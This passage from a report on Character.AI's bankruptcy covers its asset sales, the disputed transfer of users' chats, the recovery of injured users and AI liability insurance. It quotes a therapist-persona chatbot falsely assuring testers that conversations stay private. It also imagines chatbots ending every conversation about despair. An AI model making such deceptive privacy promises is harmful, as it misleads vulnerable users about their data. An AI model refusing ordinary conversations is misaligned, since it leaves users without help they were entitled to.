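| What it would get | A permanent, non-exclusive licence to technology, and certain legal claims | The brand, app, website and AI models, with adult users' accounts and chats |
| Price | $20 million | $24.7 million in cash, over $32 million in total |
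| What it would not get | The platform or user data | Accounts and data of users under 18 |

Disney's licence covers code and patents, including the systems for moderating content and checking ages. According to Infobae, Disney paid $5.5 million of the price and a $2 million deposit in September, before the bankruptcy, and owes the remaining $12.5 million when the deal closes.

Smirks and Pangs, a company formed on November 13, first offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep the backer of Smirks and Pangs secret, but the judge approved the company as the opening bidder only on condition that the backer be named. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

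The two figures reported for the winning bid describe the same offer. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the total as over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The broadcaster CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* gives only the cash portion, based on court documents. The remaining $7 million or so is non-cash and probably includes debts that the buyer would take over, as the opening bid did.

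Neither sale was final as of December 5, 2026. Judge Brendan Shannon was due to hear objections on December 7 and 8, and the company hoped to close both deals around December 31. Another bidder, Immersive Holdings, could buy the platform if Smirks and Pangs dropped out.

### The chats in the sale

In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale of Character.AI. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) explains their objection. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including conversations about suicide and eating disorders with "therapist" and "physician" characters. Each chat was linked to a profile, an IP address and any risk score the company had given the user. Under the terms then proposed, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy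 policy or delete chats when users asked, and it could resell the data.

Some users had reason to expect their chats to stay private. When consumer groups tested a Character.AI character posing as a therapist, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). The company's privacy policy allowed it to disclose information in a sale of its assets, but a separate notice said it did not sell personal information for money (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy*). The company updated the policy on July 1, when it was already looking for a buyer (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

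This ambiguity matters because bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data that a company promised not to transfer. Before approving a sale that would break such a promise, the court must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise it. The U.S. Trustee, which oversees bankruptcy cases for the Justice Department, asked for an ombudsman, and Lucy Thomson took the role on November 18, less than three weeks before the hearing.

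Character.AI replied on December 2 that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said Smirks and Pangs would run the platform, and adult users' chats would move with it so that those users could continue their conversations. Accounts of users under 18 and the associated data would not transfer.

The reply answers part of the objection, since most adult users would probably prefer to keep their accounts. But the chats of teenagers who gave a false age may still be included in the sale. The company did not say what would happen to the excluded chats. Deleting them would protect the children's privacy but could destroy evidence their families need for a lawsuit.

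Excluding chats from a sale doesn't remove what the models learned from them. Character.AI has disclosed that it trains its models on users' conversations, and the buyer would get the models. The attorneys general also asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data. They cited FTC orders that made companies destroy such models, including a 2022 order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its children's app Kurbo. That remedy would be much harsher here, because a companion app has little to sell without its models.

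The bankruptcy of 23andMe, a genetic testing company, shows how a court might decide who keeps the records when a chatbot company fails. More than two dozen states sued to stop the sale of 23andMe customers' DNA data to a drug company for $256 million. A nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder then won with a bid of $305 million and promised to keep the privacy policies and let customers delete their data. The judge approved that sale in June 2025, although five states still objected, according to KIOS's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe* (2025). The data was going back to 23andMe's own management, whereas Character.AI's users would be trusting a company less than two months old.

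Professional rules bind a therapist who takes over a practice, regardless of the sale contract's terms, and a licensing board can punish a breach. Even strict promises from a chatbot's buyer, by contrast, depend on what the court writes into its order and on whether anyone checks that the buyer complies.

Character.AI planned to shut down its platform if both bidders withdrew. Millions of people would have lost their chatbot companions on the same day, and no rule would have required the company to find help for users who depended on them.

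### What injured users can collect

A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which stops most lawsuits against the company. An injured user has to file a claim with the bankruptcy court instead, or ask the judge for permission to continue the suit. An injury claim is normally unsecured, so it is paid after lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy. If there isn't enough money left to pay unsecured creditors in full, they share it in proportion to what each is owed.

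The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash. Disney paid $5.5 million of that before the filing, which leaves about $39 million to cover debts of at least $50 million, continuing losses, and fees for lawyers and bankers. If $20 million remained for $60 million of unsecured claims, a family with a $3 million claim would get $1 million. A larger jury award would also be paid at one-third of its value.

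Suing the buyer instead would be difficult. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI asks for a sale "free and clear" of claims, which is standard in bankruptcy. The old company keeps its liabilities and pays creditors from the sale price. Without this protection, bidders would offer less or stay away, which would also hurt injured users. The buyer would still be responsible for what its chatbots do after the sale and for any debts it agrees to take on.

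Users who don't yet know they have a claim present a harder problem. In 2016, a federal appeals court let people sue the new General Motors over faulty ignition switches, despite an order selling it the old company's assets free and clear of earlier claims, because the old company had not properly notified them during its bankruptcy. A person who became psychotic after months of conversation with a chatbot character might make a similar argument, but would need to show that the company knew enough to notify them.

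When a therapist is insured, the insurer can pay an injured client even if the therapist's own assets wouldn't cover the claim. None of the state chatbot laws described earlier requires an operator to carry insurance, so if the company fails, injured users may be able to collect only from the sale of its assets.

### What states can still enforce

The automatic stay has an exception for governments using their "police and regulatory power". Courts apply two tests, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual* calls the pecuniary interest test and the public policy test. Under the first, courts consider whether the government is protecting the public or its own financial interest in the company's property, and under the second, whether it is enforcing public policy or settling private disputes.

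Pennsylvania's request for an order against fake doctors fits the exception well. It is less clear whether a suit for money does. Mayer Brown (2020) notes that it can be hard to tell whether a state is acting as a regulator or as another creditor. In the bankruptcy of the mortgage lender First Alliance, the FTC and several attorneys general had to appeal before a court would let their consumer protection suits proceed (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Reversing the Bankruptcy Court's Order Regarding the Automatic Stay*).

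An exception in bankruptcy law lets a court decide how much a bankrupt company owes a state in penalties, but the state must go back to the bankruptcy court to collect. A $10 million penalty against Character Technologies could reduce what families receive if the bankruptcy court ranked it equally with their claims.

States may therefore gain more by controlling what the buyer does next. Alaska's acting attorney general warned that Character.AI's limits on minors are voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*. The court could make those limits a condition of the sale. Washington's and Oregon's companion chatbot laws take effect on January 1, 2027, the day after the sale is expected to close, and would apply to the new owner as they would have applied to the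 old one.

### Why Google's deal matters

Character Technologies lost its most valuable people to Google and then to Disney before it went bankrupt. Google rehired the founders in 2024 as part of its licensing deal. Disney later hired 66 of the company's 86 employees, including the chief executive, and expects to pay them $180 million over three years, Realtid reports. That sum is nine times what Disney would pay for the licence, and none of it goes to creditors.

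Lawyers call a deal a reverse acquihire when the buyer hires the key staff and licenses the technology without acquiring the company. The buyer can then argue that the company's liabilities stay with the company. Disney drafted a court order stating that its deal was not a merger. Infobae quotes John Newman, a law professor and former FTC official, as saying that corporate law has long had protections meant to stop buyers from taking only a company's assets, but that they weren't designed for deals like this.

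The attorneys general complained that Disney had secured the sale for itself before the bankruptcy began (Archer 2026, *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale*). Disney can reply that employees are free to change jobs and that its early payments helped keep the platform running. The judge let the sale process continue but did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated. Disney would also buy "certain Company claims", which could include claims that creditors might want the company to pursue.

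Google argued that it was a separate company from Character Technologies and that Sewell Setzer died before it signed the licence. Judge Conway still let the claims against Google continue, because it had allegedly helped Character Technologies before the deal. If Character Technologies went bankrupt, the automatic stay would normally protect only that company. Users could still sue Google and the founders, who may be the only defendants worth suing over a large claim.

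In Florida, though, a defendant in a negligence case generally pays only for its own share of the fault, even if another defendant can't pay. If a jury awarded $10 million and found Google 20% responsible, Google would owe $2 million, and the family would have to seek the rest in the chatbot company's bankruptcy. Google would therefore have an incentive to argue that the bankrupt company was more at fault.

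### Insurance for harm caused by AI

Insurance could fill this gap, but some insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies usually cover bodily injury, so a chatbot operator whose insurer adopted one could lose cover for a user's death.

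Insurers worry partly because many chatbot claims could arrive at once. Therapists make their mistakes separately, so premiums from those who are never sued cover the few who are, but one bad model update can affect every user of a chatbot in the same week. Insurers can also use decades of claims to price coverage for therapists, while they have no verdict against a chatbot company over a death to guide them.

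Other companies have started selling insurance for AI systems. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected, for example because its accuracy has fallen. This suits a customer service bot that misquotes prices, but it would do little for the divorced man, whose chatbot may work exactly as it did when he signed up. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded the same year, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits, so a business has to pass tests before it gets cover.

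The present insurance market may be too small to cover the largest developers. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than 2% of what Meta agreed to pay the states.

### Whether required insurance could regulate chatbots

A legislature could require every companion chatbot operator to buy liability insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect the product, charge careless companies more, and refuse to cover the worst. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes do this better than governments, because they have detailed data on losses and their own money at stake. Before covering a companion app, an insurer might demand age checks that work and a tested crisis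 protocol, and it could check both again at each renewal.

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued that insurers often do little to make their customers safer, since pricing a risk or excluding it can be easier than reducing it. Malpractice insurance partly supports their view. It ensures that injured clients can collect compensation, but an insurer that asks a counsellor a few questions once a year knows far less about the therapy than a supervisor does.

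An insurer also cares only about harm it may have to pay for. It would press an operator to protect suicidal teenagers, whose families sue, but a lonely adult who talks to a chatbot every night costs it nothing unless he can win a lawsuit. It might even prefer the chatbot to end every conversation about despair.

Required insurance would be more useful as a guarantee that claims are paid. The law could set minimum cover in proportion to the number of users, forbid exclusions for suicide and self-harm, and make operators pay in advance for tail cover that would survive a bankruptcy. If this had cost Character.AI $1 a year for each of its 12 million monthly users, the annual bill would have equalled about six weeks of its losses. Nobody knows whether an insurer would have accepted that price. If none would, the requirement would have closed the company unless the state had provided the cover,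 and adults who were getting some good from the service would have lost it.
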